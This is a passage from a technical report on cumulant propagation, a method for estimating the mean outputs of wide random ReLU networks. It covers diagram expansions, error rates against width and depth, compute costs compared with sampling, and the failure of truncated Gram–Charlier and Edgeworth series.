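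Wu and colleagues describe their diagrams as essentially those of the cluster expansion. In Mayer's graphs a line always joins two particles, because the energy is a sum over pairs. In the network diagrams a group can join any number of neurons, because a third-order cumulant, for example, involves three variables at once. If the totals are jointly Gaussian, only pairs remain and the resemblance is very close. The main diagrams for the third cumulant of three activations are then the four connected graphs of three gas particles, which are three chains and a triangle. For three ReLU neurons with zero means, unit variances and pairwise correlations of 0.1, each chain contributes 0.5 × 0.399 × 0.5 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010, and the triangle adds only 0.00006. Gaussian totals therefore produce activations with a third cumulant of about 0.003. This cumulant carries into the next layer, and no estimate limited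 to covariances can represent it.

The proof covers polynomial activation functions, for which the sum is finite. For a ReLU, the sum is infinite and may not converge, so the algorithm keeps only a finite set of diagrams.

### Two correlated ReLUs

The covariance of two activations with jointly Gaussian totals is the simplest case that involves a correlation. All cumulants above order two are zero, so every group has one or two dots. The ban on self-loops then rules out single dots and forces each pair to have one dot in each circle. Both circles must therefore have the same number of dots, k. There are k! ways to pair them up, and each contributes cᵏ, where c is the covariance of the two totals. One factor of k! cancels, and connectedness rules out k = 0, which leaves

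Cov(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)) = h₁(1)h₂(1)c + h₁(2)h₂(2)c²/2 + h₁(3)h₂(3)c³/6 + …

If φ is a step function, this becomes the series in r for the two neurons at the start of the report. For two ReLU neurons with zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.1, the first term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0250 and the second is 0.399² × 0.1²/2 = 0.0008. Their sum, 0.0258, matches the exact value to four decimal places. The average product of the two activations is 0.185, compared with 0.159 if they were independent.

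| Correlation of the totals | First term | First two terms | Exact covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 |
| 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.2895 | 0.2956 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3296 | 0.3408 |

The last row pairs a neuron with itself, so the covariance is a variance, and the first term leaves out more than a quarter of it. Making the network wider shrinks the typical correlation between different neurons, but a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so the algorithm computes variances separately.

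Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived the same series for general activation functions, written in terms of derivatives of the mean activation. They checked it for ReLUs with a correlation of 0.5 and means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation that other researchers published in 2019.

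### The algorithm at orders one and two

With K = 2, the algorithm tracks a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ:

1. Start with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, which describes independent standard Gaussian inputs.
2. Multiply by the next layer's weights: replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. If this was the output layer, stop and return μ.
4. For each neuron i, let Y be a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. Compute aᵢ = E[φ(Y)], bᵢ = E[φ(Y)²] and the Hermite coefficient hᵢ(1).
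5. Replace μᵢ with aᵢ and Σᵢᵢ with bᵢ − aᵢ². For each pair of different neurons, multiply Σᵢⱼ by hᵢ(1)hⱼ(1).
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 uses only the first term of the covariance series. For ReLUs, it multiplies the covariance between two neurons by each neuron's probability of being active. The averages in step 4 are one-dimensional integrals with exact formulas for ReLUs. For example, the mean activation is μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ), where g is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x.

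With K = 1, the algorithm tracks the means and a single variance v, shared by the whole layer:

1. Start with μ = 0 and v = 1.
2. Replace μ with Wμ, and give each neuron i the variance σᵢ² = v × (the sum of its squared incoming weights).
3. If this was the output layer, stop and return μ.
4. Compute aᵢ and bᵢ as before, using the variance σᵢ².
5. Replace μᵢ with aᵢ, and v with the average of bᵢ − aᵢ² over the layer.
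6. Go back to step 2.

This version treats the activations in a layer as uncorrelated, but it still needs the variance of each ReLU's total input, because the means alone do not determine the next layer's means. For example, a ReLU whose total input has mean zero has a mean activation of 0.399σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that input.

For a network with one hidden layer, both versions give the exact mean output, because the totals in that layer are Gaussian. Errors begin at the second activation function. For example, a third ReLU could receive the first activation minus the second from the two ReLU neurons with correlation 0.1. Both activations have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the K = 2 algorithm estimates their covariance as 0.025. The third neuron's total then has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.632, which gives a mean activation of 0.399 × √0.632 = 0.317.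 The K = 1 estimate is 0.329, and the true value is 0.268.

Tracking the covariance helps here, but most of the error comes from treating the third neuron's total as Gaussian. The total is exactly zero whenever the first two neurons are both inactive, which happens more than a quarter of the time. A total over hundreds of weakly correlated activations is usually much closer to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, which is why the method suits wide networks.

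The algorithm returns only means, but its other cumulants can be useful too. Fischer and colleagues point out that the average squared error between the outputs and a fixed target depends only on the mean and covariance of the outputs. This error equals the squared distance from the mean to the target plus the sum of the output variances. Third-order and higher cumulants in earlier layers can affect the error only by changing the final mean and covariance.

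### Earlier versions

The oldest parts of the method come from work on networks with random internal variables. Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, studied units that pass a Gaussian variable through a nonlinear function, and already had formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU. In 2018 Gast and Roth used such formulas to pass means and variances through a whole network, but they left out the covariances, which can cause large errors. For example, if m neurons all copy the same standard Gaussian input and the output is their average, the output equals the input and has variance 1, but a method that ignores covariances gives 1/m.

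Wright and colleagues added the covariances. On random ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer, they compared the output variance found by sampling with their prediction. The ratio averaged 1.010 for four layers and 1.016 for eight. Fischer and colleagues had already used Feynman diagrams to describe how to pass cumulants of any order through a network, but they worked mostly with means and covariances.

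Christiano and colleagues proposed cumulant propagation under that name in 2022, for arithmetic circuits, which are built from additions and multiplications. Their simplest version tracks only means, and it estimates the average of the square of a standard Gaussian as 0 instead of 1. The next version tracks covariances and treats any three quantities as jointly Gaussian. For a gate that multiplies A by B, it estimates

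Cov(AB, C) ≈ E[A] Cov(B, C) + E[B] Cov(A, C),

which leaves out only the third cumulant κ(A, B, C). The full version takes advice on which cumulants to track.

Christiano and colleagues judged this inadequate because of its negative estimates for squares. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the algorithm tracks Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z). Setting the missing covariance to zero gives

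E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] ≈ 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

In reality, two variables that are both so strongly correlated with Y must be correlated with each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues think the best guess is probably 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which assumes the least beyond what is known (formally, it maximizes entropy). With a covariance of 0.81, the estimate becomes 0.42.

Christiano and colleagues also give an example with one variable. Let X have mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and set the unknown sixth cumulant to zero. Then E[X⁴] = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,515, so the estimate of E[(100X − X³)²] is 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085. They give −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment. No distribution with these cumulants has the highest entropy, so a maximum-entropy guess cannot replace the estimate. Raising negative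 estimates to zero would discard information the algorithm had computed, and the estimate of a sum would no longer always equal the sum of the estimates. Tracking every covariance prevents the first failure with a moderate amount of extra computation, but they knew of no way to prevent such failures at higher orders without an exponential slowdown.

The K = 2 algorithm above avoids negative variances. Its activation step rescales a valid covariance matrix and then only adds to the variances, since every term in the series for a variance is positive or zero. Algorithms with K = 3 or higher have no such guarantee. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the 2026 algorithm as a form of the 2022 one with new details, such as the separate treatment of variances. ARC found these details only after it set out to outperform sampling.

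Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, remove the truncation from the covariance step. They derive exact covariances for several activation functions, including the ReLU and the step function, when the totals are Gaussian. Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output. Wu and colleagues find that using exact covariances between different neurons would hardly change the error in wide random networks.

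Even with exact covariances, the method assumes that each neuron's total input is Gaussian, and Kuang and Lin construct a network in which this assumption fails badly. The first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The second neuron is active only if it receives more than 3, which never happens. A Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time, so the method predicts that the second neuron is sometimes active. Increasing the weight on the second neuron's output can make the error arbitrarily large.

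## Which terms can be dropped and what error remains

Kuang and Lin's example shows that a truncated expansion can be badly wrong on a network designed to make it fail. Wide random networks are easier because each total adds up many activations with weights of random sign, so much of the sum cancels. Wu and colleagues worked out how fast each cumulant shrinks as such a network gets wider. Those rates determine which terms an algorithm can drop and how much error remains.

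### How large each cumulant is

Suppose first that the activations X₁, …, Xₙ of a layer are independent. Every joint cumulant of different activations is then zero, and the rule for multiplying by the weights simplifies to

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σₛ Wᵢₛ Wⱼₛ Wₖₛ κ₃(Xₛ),

where κ₃(Xₛ) is the third cumulant of a single activation. At order r, each of the n terms contains r weights. A typical weight has size √(2/n), so each term has a size of about 1/√(nʳ), leaving out constant factors. The products of weights usually have random signs, and adding n such terms multiplies the size by only √n. The mean square of the cumulant, averaged over the random weights, is then proportional to n¹⁻ʳ.

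The exception is a cumulant in which every neuron appears an even number of times. In κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂), for example, each weight is squared, so the weights do not cause cancellation. Adding n terms therefore multiplies the size by n, and the mean square is proportional to n²⁻ʳ.

| Cumulant of the totals | Mean square | Typical size at n = 256, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 1 | 1 |
| variance | 1 | 1 |
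| covariance of two neurons | 1/n | 0.06 |
| third order | 1/n² | 0.004 |
| fourth order, neurons in pairs | 1/n² | 0.004 |
| fourth order, otherwise | 1/n³ | 0.0002 |
| fifth order | 1/n⁴ | 0.00002 |

Cumulants above order two shrink as the network widens, so the totals approach a Gaussian distribution, as in the central limit theorem. But a fourth-order cumulant whose neurons come in pairs is as large as a third-order one, so an algorithm that selects terms strictly by order can drop terms as large as those it keeps.

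A similar exception appears in the theory that fixes the input and averages over the weights. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers two neurons in the same layer of a random ReLU network. Their totals are uncorrelated but dependent, because both scale with the overall size of the previous layer's activations. If the totals have variance 1, the covariance of their squares grows by about 5/n with each layer.

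Real activations are correlated, so the proof needs a bound that covers their joint cumulants as well. Wu and colleagues take products of any number of a layer's cumulants, in which shared neurons link all the factors, and sum them over all the neurons. They prove that such a sum grows no faster than n if the activation functions are polynomials. One example is the sum of Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)² over all i and j. The n terms with i = j are squared variances, which add up to about n. The other roughly n² terms are squared covariances, each about 1/n, which also add up to about n. If every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.5, the sum would grow like n² instead. The bound resembles the result for Mayer's gas, in which the total of a connected graph grows in proportion to the volume.

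The proof of the bound goes layer by layer. At the input, the only nonzero cumulants are the variances, so linked factors must all refer to the same neuron and the sum is exactly n. An activation function replaces each cumulant with connected diagrams, which keeps all the factors linked. Averaging over the next weights then matches the factors in pairs. Each pair contributes a factor of 2/n and can split at most one extra piece off the product. That piece contributes at most a factor of n, which the 2/n offsets.

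### A rule for dropping diagrams

In the diagram formula, a group of m dots contributes a cumulant with a mean square of about 1/nᵐ⁻¹, or 1/nᵐ⁻² if the group has an even number of dots in every circle it touches. A diagram's exponent is the sum of the exponents of its groups. The Hermite coefficients don't shrink with width, so they don't affect this sum. For a mean squared error of order n⁻ᴷ, the algorithm keeps the diagrams with an exponent below K and drops the rest.

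In the covariance series for two different neurons, the term in cᵏ has exponent k. With K = 2, only the first term survives, which is why the K = 2 algorithm multiplies each covariance by just two Hermite coefficients. With K = 3, the c² term returns, along with terms for the third- and fourth-order cumulants of the two totals. One of these is

h₁(2)h₂(2)κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂)/4,

which is of size 1/n, just like c².

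The rule also gives the main error at K = 2. The algorithm estimates a neuron's mean activation as h(0), which leaves out the corrections h(3)κ₃/6 and h(4)κ₄/24, both of size 1/n. Its estimated means are therefore off by about 1/n, so their mean squared error is of order 1/n². The K = 3 algorithm includes both corrections.

One term of the covariance series is enough here only because different neurons are weakly correlated. Other networks may need more. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports that the series needs at least four terms in practice to outperform an approximation from 2019.

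### A neuron paired with itself

When the covariance series pairs a neuron with itself, c is the variance of the neuron's total, which doesn't shrink with width. For the earlier ReLU, whose total has mean 0 and variance 1, the first term is 0.25 and the first two sum to 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341. The next nonzero term, 0.399²/24, raises the sum to 0.336, and the one after that raises it only to 0.338, because the terms shrink slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k^2.5. None of these values depends on n, so a wider network has the same error.

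The error doesn't average out in the next layer either. A second-layer total has a variance of about Σₛ Wᵢₛ² Var(Xₛ), with no negative terms. If we estimate every Var(Xₛ) from only the first term of the series, each is 27 percent too low, and so is the sum. For a second-layer ReLU whose total has mean zero, the estimated mean activation is then 14 percent too low at any width. With three terms, it is still 0.7 percent too low. Sampling error keeps shrinking as samples are added, so with enough samples, sampling is more accurate than either estimate at any width.

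Higher orders have the same problem whenever a neuron appears more than once. For each diagram with a factor of that neuron's variance, there are infinitely many others with more factors of it, and all of them shrink with n at the same rate, so no finite selection can be accurate. Wu and colleagues had to make two changes to the algorithm to remove these errors. Their experiments confirm that without these changes, the error stops falling as width increases.

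### Power cumulants

The first change is to sum the infinite family exactly. Because the Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, the whole variance series for a neuron with a Gaussian total adds up to

E[φ(Z)²] − E[φ(Z)]².

For the ReLU above, the two averages give a variance of 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341, with no series to truncate. At K = 2 this is the entire correction, and the algorithm makes it when it sets each variance to bᵢ − aᵢ².

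For larger K, Wu and colleagues use what they call power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different activations. Every cumulant with a repeated neuron can be rewritten in terms of them. For example,

κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X] Cov(X, Y).

No neuron appears twice in the same covariance on the right-hand side. The algorithm then treats the square of the activation function as another activation function, with its own Hermite coefficients, and applies the diagram formula only to different neurons. The coefficients include all the effects of each neuron's own mean and variance, and the remaining terms shrink as width increases.

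For two ReLU neurons with outputs X and Y, κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X]Cov(X, Y). If their preactivations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.1, the first term in the Hermite expansion of Cov(X², Y) is 0.798 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.040, where 0.798 and 0.5 are the first Hermite coefficients of the squared ReLU and the ReLU. Subtracting 2 × 0.399 × 0.025 = 0.020 leaves κ(X, X, Y) ≈ 0.020. The coefficients have exact formulas for every power of a ReLU, and converting power cumulants such as Cov(X², Y) to ordinary ones takes a fixed number of operations per entry.

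### One number in place of a tensor

The second change concerns odd K. When K is even, every cumulant above order K has a mean square of order n⁻ᴷ or less, so the algorithm can ignore them all. When K is odd, the cumulants of order K + 1 in which neurons appear in pairs have a mean square of order n¹⁻ᴷ, which is too large to ignore. These are the variances when K = 1 and the fourth-order cumulants κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) when K = 3.

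Tracking all the cumulants of order K + 1 would cost as much as raising K by one. Wu and colleagues found that a single number is enough, the full trace. At K = 1 it is the sum of the variances, Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ). At K = 3 it is

T = Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ).

The case K = 1 shows why this works. Write the covariance matrix of the activations as vI + R, where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and R is the remainder, whose diagonal entries add up to zero. A next-layer neuron with the list of weights w has a total with variance

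v|w|² + wᵀRw.

The algorithm keeps the first part and drops the second. Over random weights, the second part averages to zero, and its mean square is 8/n² times the sum of the squared entries of R. That sum grows no faster than n, so the mean squared error in the variance is of order 1/n, which is the order allowed for K = 1. Dropping v as well would leave an error that does not shrink as n grows.

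At K = 3, the algorithm reconstructs the next layer's fourth-order cumulants from T as if the fourth-order tensor looked the same from every direction:

κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) ≈ T/(n(n + 2)) × (|wᵢ|²|wⱼ|² + 2(wᵢ·wⱼ)²).

Here wᵢ is the list of weights into neuron i. Gaussian weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so this is the only part of the tensor with a nonzero average after the next layer's weights multiply it. At width 256, keeping only this part replaces about 183 million distinct tensor entries with one number.

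### Factoring the largest tensor

Most of the computation goes into multiplying the order-K tensor by the weights, which takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. For K ≥ 3, Wu and colleagues save a factor of n without changing the answer, by never writing the tensor out in full. At K = 3 they store three matrices A, B and C such that

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Σₜ Aᵢₜ Bⱼₜ Cₖₜ,

averaged over the six orderings of i, j and k. Multiplying the tensor by W then amounts to computing WA, WB and WC. The number of terms in the sum is proportional to n, so this takes about n³ operations instead of n⁴.

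The truncation makes the factoring possible. In the third cumulant of three activations, a chain diagram from i through j to k contributes a product of two covariances, cᵢⱼcⱼₖ, along with Hermite coefficients. These products fit the factored form, with one term for each possible middle neuron. The triangle diagram contributes cᵢⱼcⱼₖcᵢₖ, which does not factor this way, but the algorithm drops it because its exponent is 3. The third-order cumulants from the previous layer are already in factored form, and the corrections for repeated neurons can be factored too.

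For larger K, the same rule excludes loops in the diagrams that involve K different neurons, and a diagram without loops either comes from a single cumulant or can be cut in two at one neuron. But the list of terms gets longer with depth. At K = 3, each layer adds another 6n terms, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 applies to networks of fixed depth L as the width n grows, with polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. For a chosen tolerance ε, which may shrink as n grows but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, the theorem guarantees an estimate with a mean squared error of order ε² in at most order n²/ε² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, so the two operation counts match up to a constant factor.

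Theorem 5.2 covers stricter tolerances, where ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. The factorized algorithm then needs order n/ε² operations, n times fewer than sampling. Both theorems bound the error averaged over random weights, so the error for a particular network can be larger. The limit on how fast ε may shrink keeps K bounded, because the algorithm uses the smallest K for which n⁻ᴷ is at most ε².

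The table gives the largest term in Wu and colleagues' operation counts for ReLU networks. For comparison, the last column gives the approximate number of operations needed for sampling with nᴷ runs, whose mean squared error falls at the same rate.

| K | Mean squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorized algorithm | Sampling with nᴷ runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1/n | 4n²L | same | 2n³L |
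| 2 | order 1/n² | 7n³L | same | 2n⁴L |
| 3 | order 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² | 2n⁵L |
| 4 | order 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² | 2n⁶L |

At K = 2, for instance, the algorithm takes about as much compute as 3.5n runs, or roughly 900 at width 256, while its error falls with width at the same rate as the error of n² runs. The smaller terms are not always negligible; for the basic algorithm with K = 3, the next term adds about 42 percent at width 256. The counts also exclude duplicate work on symmetric tensors, which the current code does but a better implementation could avoid.

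In the table, even the basic algorithm takes n times less computation than sampling, but Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that it matches sampling, because K must be a whole number. If ε² is just below 1/n², K = 2 is no longer enough, and the basic algorithm needs K = 3, which takes about n⁴ operations. Sampling at that tolerance also takes about n⁴. The basic algorithm therefore has its full advantage only when ε² is at or just above a power of 1/n, and the theorem also covers the tolerances in between. Factoring provides the extra factor of n that Theorem 5.2 guarantees for every sufficiently strict tolerance.

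### Following the error through the layers

The proof shows by induction that the estimated cumulants of every layer's totals have a mean squared error of order n⁻ᴷ. The induction starts from the input, whose cumulants are known exactly.

At an activation function, the algorithm drops only diagrams with an exponent of K or more, and it evaluates the rest with estimated cumulants and Hermite coefficients instead of the true ones. Expanding the error from using estimates gives a sum of products, each containing at least one error from the step before. The other factors are true cumulants and coefficients, which don't grow with n, so the products are no larger than the errors themselves.

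Multiplying by the weights adds up n errors, but it only doubles their mean square. If the estimated mean of activation s is off by eₛ, the next layer's ith mean is off by Σₛ Wᵢₛeₛ. Because the new weights are independent of the earlier layers, the mean square of this sum is 2/n times Σₛ eₛ², or twice the average squared error. Higher orders behave similarly, though the calculation is longer. Each layer multiplies the mean squared error by at most a constant and adds a new contribution of order n⁻ᴷ, so after a fixed number of layers the total is still of order n⁻ᴷ. This argument requires the weights of different layers to be independent, and training makes them dependent.

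For ReLUs, the proof is incomplete. The diagram formula becomes an infinite sum, which Wu and colleagues don't expect to converge at any fixed width. They expect it to be an asymptotic expansion instead. With a fixed number of terms, the error would shrink as width grows, about as fast as the largest terms left out. The theory of Edgeworth expansions covers such expansions for sums of independent variables. A total in a wide network is nearly such a sum, but Wu and colleagues have not worked out the details.

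Another obstacle is that a ReLU's higher Hermite coefficients grow without limit as the standard deviation σ of the total approaches zero. For a total with mean zero, h(2) is proportional to 1/σ and h(4) to 1/σ³, so halving σ makes h(4) eight times as large. A proof would have to show that neurons with nearly constant totals are too rare to matter, and extend the bound on linked sums of cumulants beyond polynomials. Wu and colleagues believe all this is possible, and in their experiments with ReLU networks the error falls at the predicted rate once the network is wide enough.

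### Choosing terms by cost

The calculation can keep some pieces of the cumulants of a given order and drop the rest. The basic algorithm keeps every piece that would add a mean squared error of order n¹⁻ᴷ or more if dropped. Wu and colleagues also built an augmented version, which keeps further pieces that would add an error of order n⁻ᴷ if dropped, provided it can pass them through a layer in about nᴷ operations.

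At K = 2, the full third-order tensor takes too much computation to include, but its partial traces, Σᵢ κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for each neuron j, are only n numbers. The augmented version tracks these and the single fourth-order trace T. At width 256, this adds 257 numbers to the 33,152 means, variances and covariances. The mean squared error is still of order 1/n², but with a smaller constant, and the leading term in the amount of computation rises from 7n³L to 11n³L.

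For K = 3 and K = 4, the leading term of the unfactorized compute doesn't change, but that term alone can be a poor guide to total compute at realistic widths. At K = 4, the second-largest term rises from 224n⁴L to 3,083n⁴L, so at width 256 each additional layer takes about six times as much compute as in the basic version.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes cumulant propagation as alternating between "deduction" steps, which each carry out one step of the computation exactly, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result to keep it manageable. One possible projection discards every cumulant above order K. The augmented version uses another, which keeps selected parts of the higher orders.

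## When adding terms stops helping

Raising K takes a lot of computation, and how much it helps depends on how the error changes with K. An expansion converges if, for a network of fixed width, the error goes to zero as K increases. The Kotecký–Preiss condition guarantees convergence for gases and magnets. The theorems for random networks show that the error goes to zero as the width n grows with K fixed, but they do not establish convergence. For each K, Wu and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a constant times n⁻ᴷ, but the constant can depend on K in any way. If it grew like K!, the bound K!/nᴷ would fall until K reached n and then rise without limit.

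As with many asymptotic series, adding terms may reduce the error for a particular network at first and then increase it, even though any fixed number of terms becomes accurate in the limit of very wide networks.

With polynomial activation functions, the expansion is finite, so a large enough K gives the exact answer at any width. This is little help in practice because there can be far too many cumulants to compute. For example, with a cubic activation function and four hidden layers, the mean output depends on cumulants of the fourth layer's totals up to order 3, the third layer's up to order 9 and the second layer's up to order 27. At width 256, a layer has more than 10³⁷ different cumulants of order 27. With ReLUs, the expansion is infinite, and Wu and colleagues expect it to be asymptotic.

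### Lists of cumulants that no distribution has

One obstacle is that if a distribution has any nonzero cumulant above order two, it has infinitely many. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved this in 1939. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states his theorem in terms of K(t), the logarithm of E[exp(tX)]: no probability distribution has a K(t) that equals a polynomial of degree 3 or higher near t = 0.

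*Staying positive* (Amoretti and Brattan, 2026) includes an example from the physics of thermal noise. With the variance set to 1, the fourth cumulant to −1.2 and all other cumulants to zero, the reconstructed probability density is negative at distances between about 3.0 and 4.5 from zero, with a minimum of −0.0043.

Those two values are also the variance and fourth cumulant of the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, the earlier example of a neuron whose total is not Gaussian. They are therefore a correct beginning of a list, and the mistake is to treat them as the whole of it. Amoretti and Brattan give inequalities that show how far off the zeros are. When the odd cumulants vanish,

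κ₄ ≥ −2κ₂² and κ₂κ₆ ≥ κ₄² − 9κ₂²κ₄ − 6κ₂⁴.

With κ₂ = 1 and κ₄ = −1.2, the sixth cumulant must be at least 6.24, and for the uniform distribution it is 6.86. The same inequality explains why Christiano and colleagues got a negative estimate for a square. The estimate treated the sixth cumulant as zero, but with a fourth cumulant of 100 it had to be at least 9,094.

This is only a limited problem for cumulant propagation, because the algorithm never constructs a density and the diagram formula works for any list of numbers. What matters is the size of the missing cumulants, which are small in a wide network. If κ₄ is −0.01, for example, the inequality allows a sixth cumulant of zero, and the contradiction appears only at some higher order. The theorem does help explain why algorithms with K = 3 or more lack the K = 2 algorithm's guarantee against negative variances, because no actual distribution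 has the cumulants they use.

The obstacle also depends on the choice of variables, as with the gas of rods. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* extends the theorem to random fields, but notes that randomly placed points can be described with factorial cumulants, which can stop at a finite order above two. The simplest example of the difference is the Poisson distribution, whose ordinary cumulants all equal its mean but whose factorial cumulants are zero after the first.

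### The same terms in a different order

Statisticians met the problem of truncation long before neural networks, when they tried to describe distributions that are almost Gaussian. The Gram–Charlier series writes the density of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 as the standard Gaussian density g(x) times a correction factor:

g(x) × [1 + κ₃He₃(x)/6 + κ₄He₄(x)/24 + …].

If the skewness κ₃ is 1 and the series stops after its term, the density is negative at x = −3. There, He₃ is −27 + 9 = −18, so the correction factor is 1 − 18/6 = −2.

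Adding more terms may not fix this. Blinnikov and Moessner (1997) point out in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions* that the series converges only if the true density falls faster than exp(−x²/4) far from the mean, which rules out exponential tails. They applied the series to a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has an exponential tail, and the approximation soon got worse as they increased the number of terms from 2 to 36.

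A single ReLU can show the same failure. Suppose its total input has a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean activation is then 0.3536, whereas a Gaussian input with the same mean and variance would give 0.3989.

| Corrections added | Gram–Charlier order | Edgeworth order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3989 | 0.3989 |
| 1 | 0.3491 | 0.3491 |
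| 2 | 0.3989 | 0.3522 |
| 3 | 0.2587 | 0.3541 |
| 4 | 0.7387 | 0.3539 |
| exact | 0.3536 | 0.3536 |

In the Gram–Charlier column, the first correction removes nine tenths of the error, the second restores it, and the estimates then swing more and more widely. The last column uses a rearrangement by the economist Francis Edgeworth, which sorts the terms by how fast they would shrink if the variable were a sum of n independent parts. The terms in κ₆ and κ₄² both shrink like 1/n², so Edgeworth's series adds them at the same step. Here they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, but the Gram–Charlier series adds the κ₆ term at order six and the κ₄² term at order eight.

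For a total that adds up n independent Laplace variables, scaled to variance 1, Edgeworth's series for the mean activation is

0.3989 × [1 − 1/(8n) + 1/(128n²) + 5/(1024n³) − 21/(32768n⁴) − …].

This series does not converge either. At n = 1, the value used in the table, the corrections start to grow after the first eight or so, and they grow without limit. At n = 100, they would shrink for hundreds of terms before growing, and by then the error would be far too small to matter.

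Blinnikov and Moessner recommend the Edgeworth series because its error is about as large as the last term kept, so one can stop adding terms when that term becomes too large. They applied the series to the velocities that cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, would give to the matter around them. With ten strings per region instead of one, the error fell by about two orders of magnitude for a fourth-order expansion and about five for a tenth-order one. Their stopping rule assumes a sum of many independent parts. It fails for the three signs at the start of the report, whose second-order corrections are all zero.

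The exponents that Wu and colleagues assign to diagrams follow Edgeworth's principle of sorting terms by powers of 1/n.

### How the error grows with depth

The theorems hold the number of layers L fixed, so they allow the constant to grow with depth at any rate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. Doubling both the depth and the width would then leave the bound unchanged, while doubling the depth alone would multiply it by 8 at K = 3. The conjecture comes from a heuristic analysis. To test it, they ran the basic algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256 with up to 12 hidden layers, and at the deeper end the error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ. The test covers depths of at most one twentieth of the width.

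They give no values for c_K and no rate at which it grows, although this growth decides whether more terms eventually hurt. Going from K to K + 1 lowers the bound only if

c_{K+1}/c_K < n/L.

If the ratio on the left never exceeded some number r, each further order would improve the bound for every network with n/L above r. If the ratio grew without limit, as it does for factorials, every network would have an order past which the bound gets worse. That order would be higher for networks that are wider relative to their depth.

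In the experiments, the turning point can come very early. Wu and colleagues tried K from 1 to 4 on widths from 4 to 256, and on narrow networks a higher K sometimes gave a larger error, especially with many layers. In some cases the mean squared error was more than ten times the variance of a single output, so running the network once on a random input would have been far more accurate. These results fit an asymptotic series with growing constants, but they also fit a series that converges for wide networks and diverges for narrow ones, and four values of K are too few to distinguish the two.

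### Critical initialization

Whether errors accumulate slowly or explode depends on the size of the random weights. Suppose that the estimated means in one layer are slightly wrong. The weights pass the errors on, and the activation function multiplies each by its average slope at that neuron. If the weights have variance C/n, the mean squared error changes in one layer by a factor of at most

χ = C × (the average of φ′(Z)²).

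For ReLUs with weight variance 2/n, C is 2. The slope is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others, so its average square is 1/2 and χ is exactly 1. Existing errors in the means then don't grow from layer to layer, but each layer adds new ones.

A network's initialization is critical if χ = 1 and the variance of the totals is stable. Each layer also multiplies the squared difference between two nearby inputs by about χ. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and nearby inputs move apart exponentially with depth. With χ = 1.5, for example, the squared difference grows by a factor of about 130 over 12 layers while it remains small. If χ is below 1, differences between inputs shrink toward zero.

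ReLU networks are critical without biases. For tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1, Wu and colleagues used weight variance 2.025/n and bias variance 0.111. These values keep the variance of the totals at 0.85. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, also requires that a small change in this variance neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Under this stricter definition, a critical tanh network has weight variance 1/n and no biases, and the variance of its totals decays slowly, roughly as 1/(2L).

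Away from criticality, the estimation problem can be easier in some respects. When differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer, the later layers hardly vary, so a straight line approximates each activation function well over the narrow range of values it receives. In a strongly chaotic network, the average output combines contributions from a huge number of small, nearly unrelated regions of input space. These can cancel so thoroughly that zero is a better estimate than any practical amount of sampling would give.

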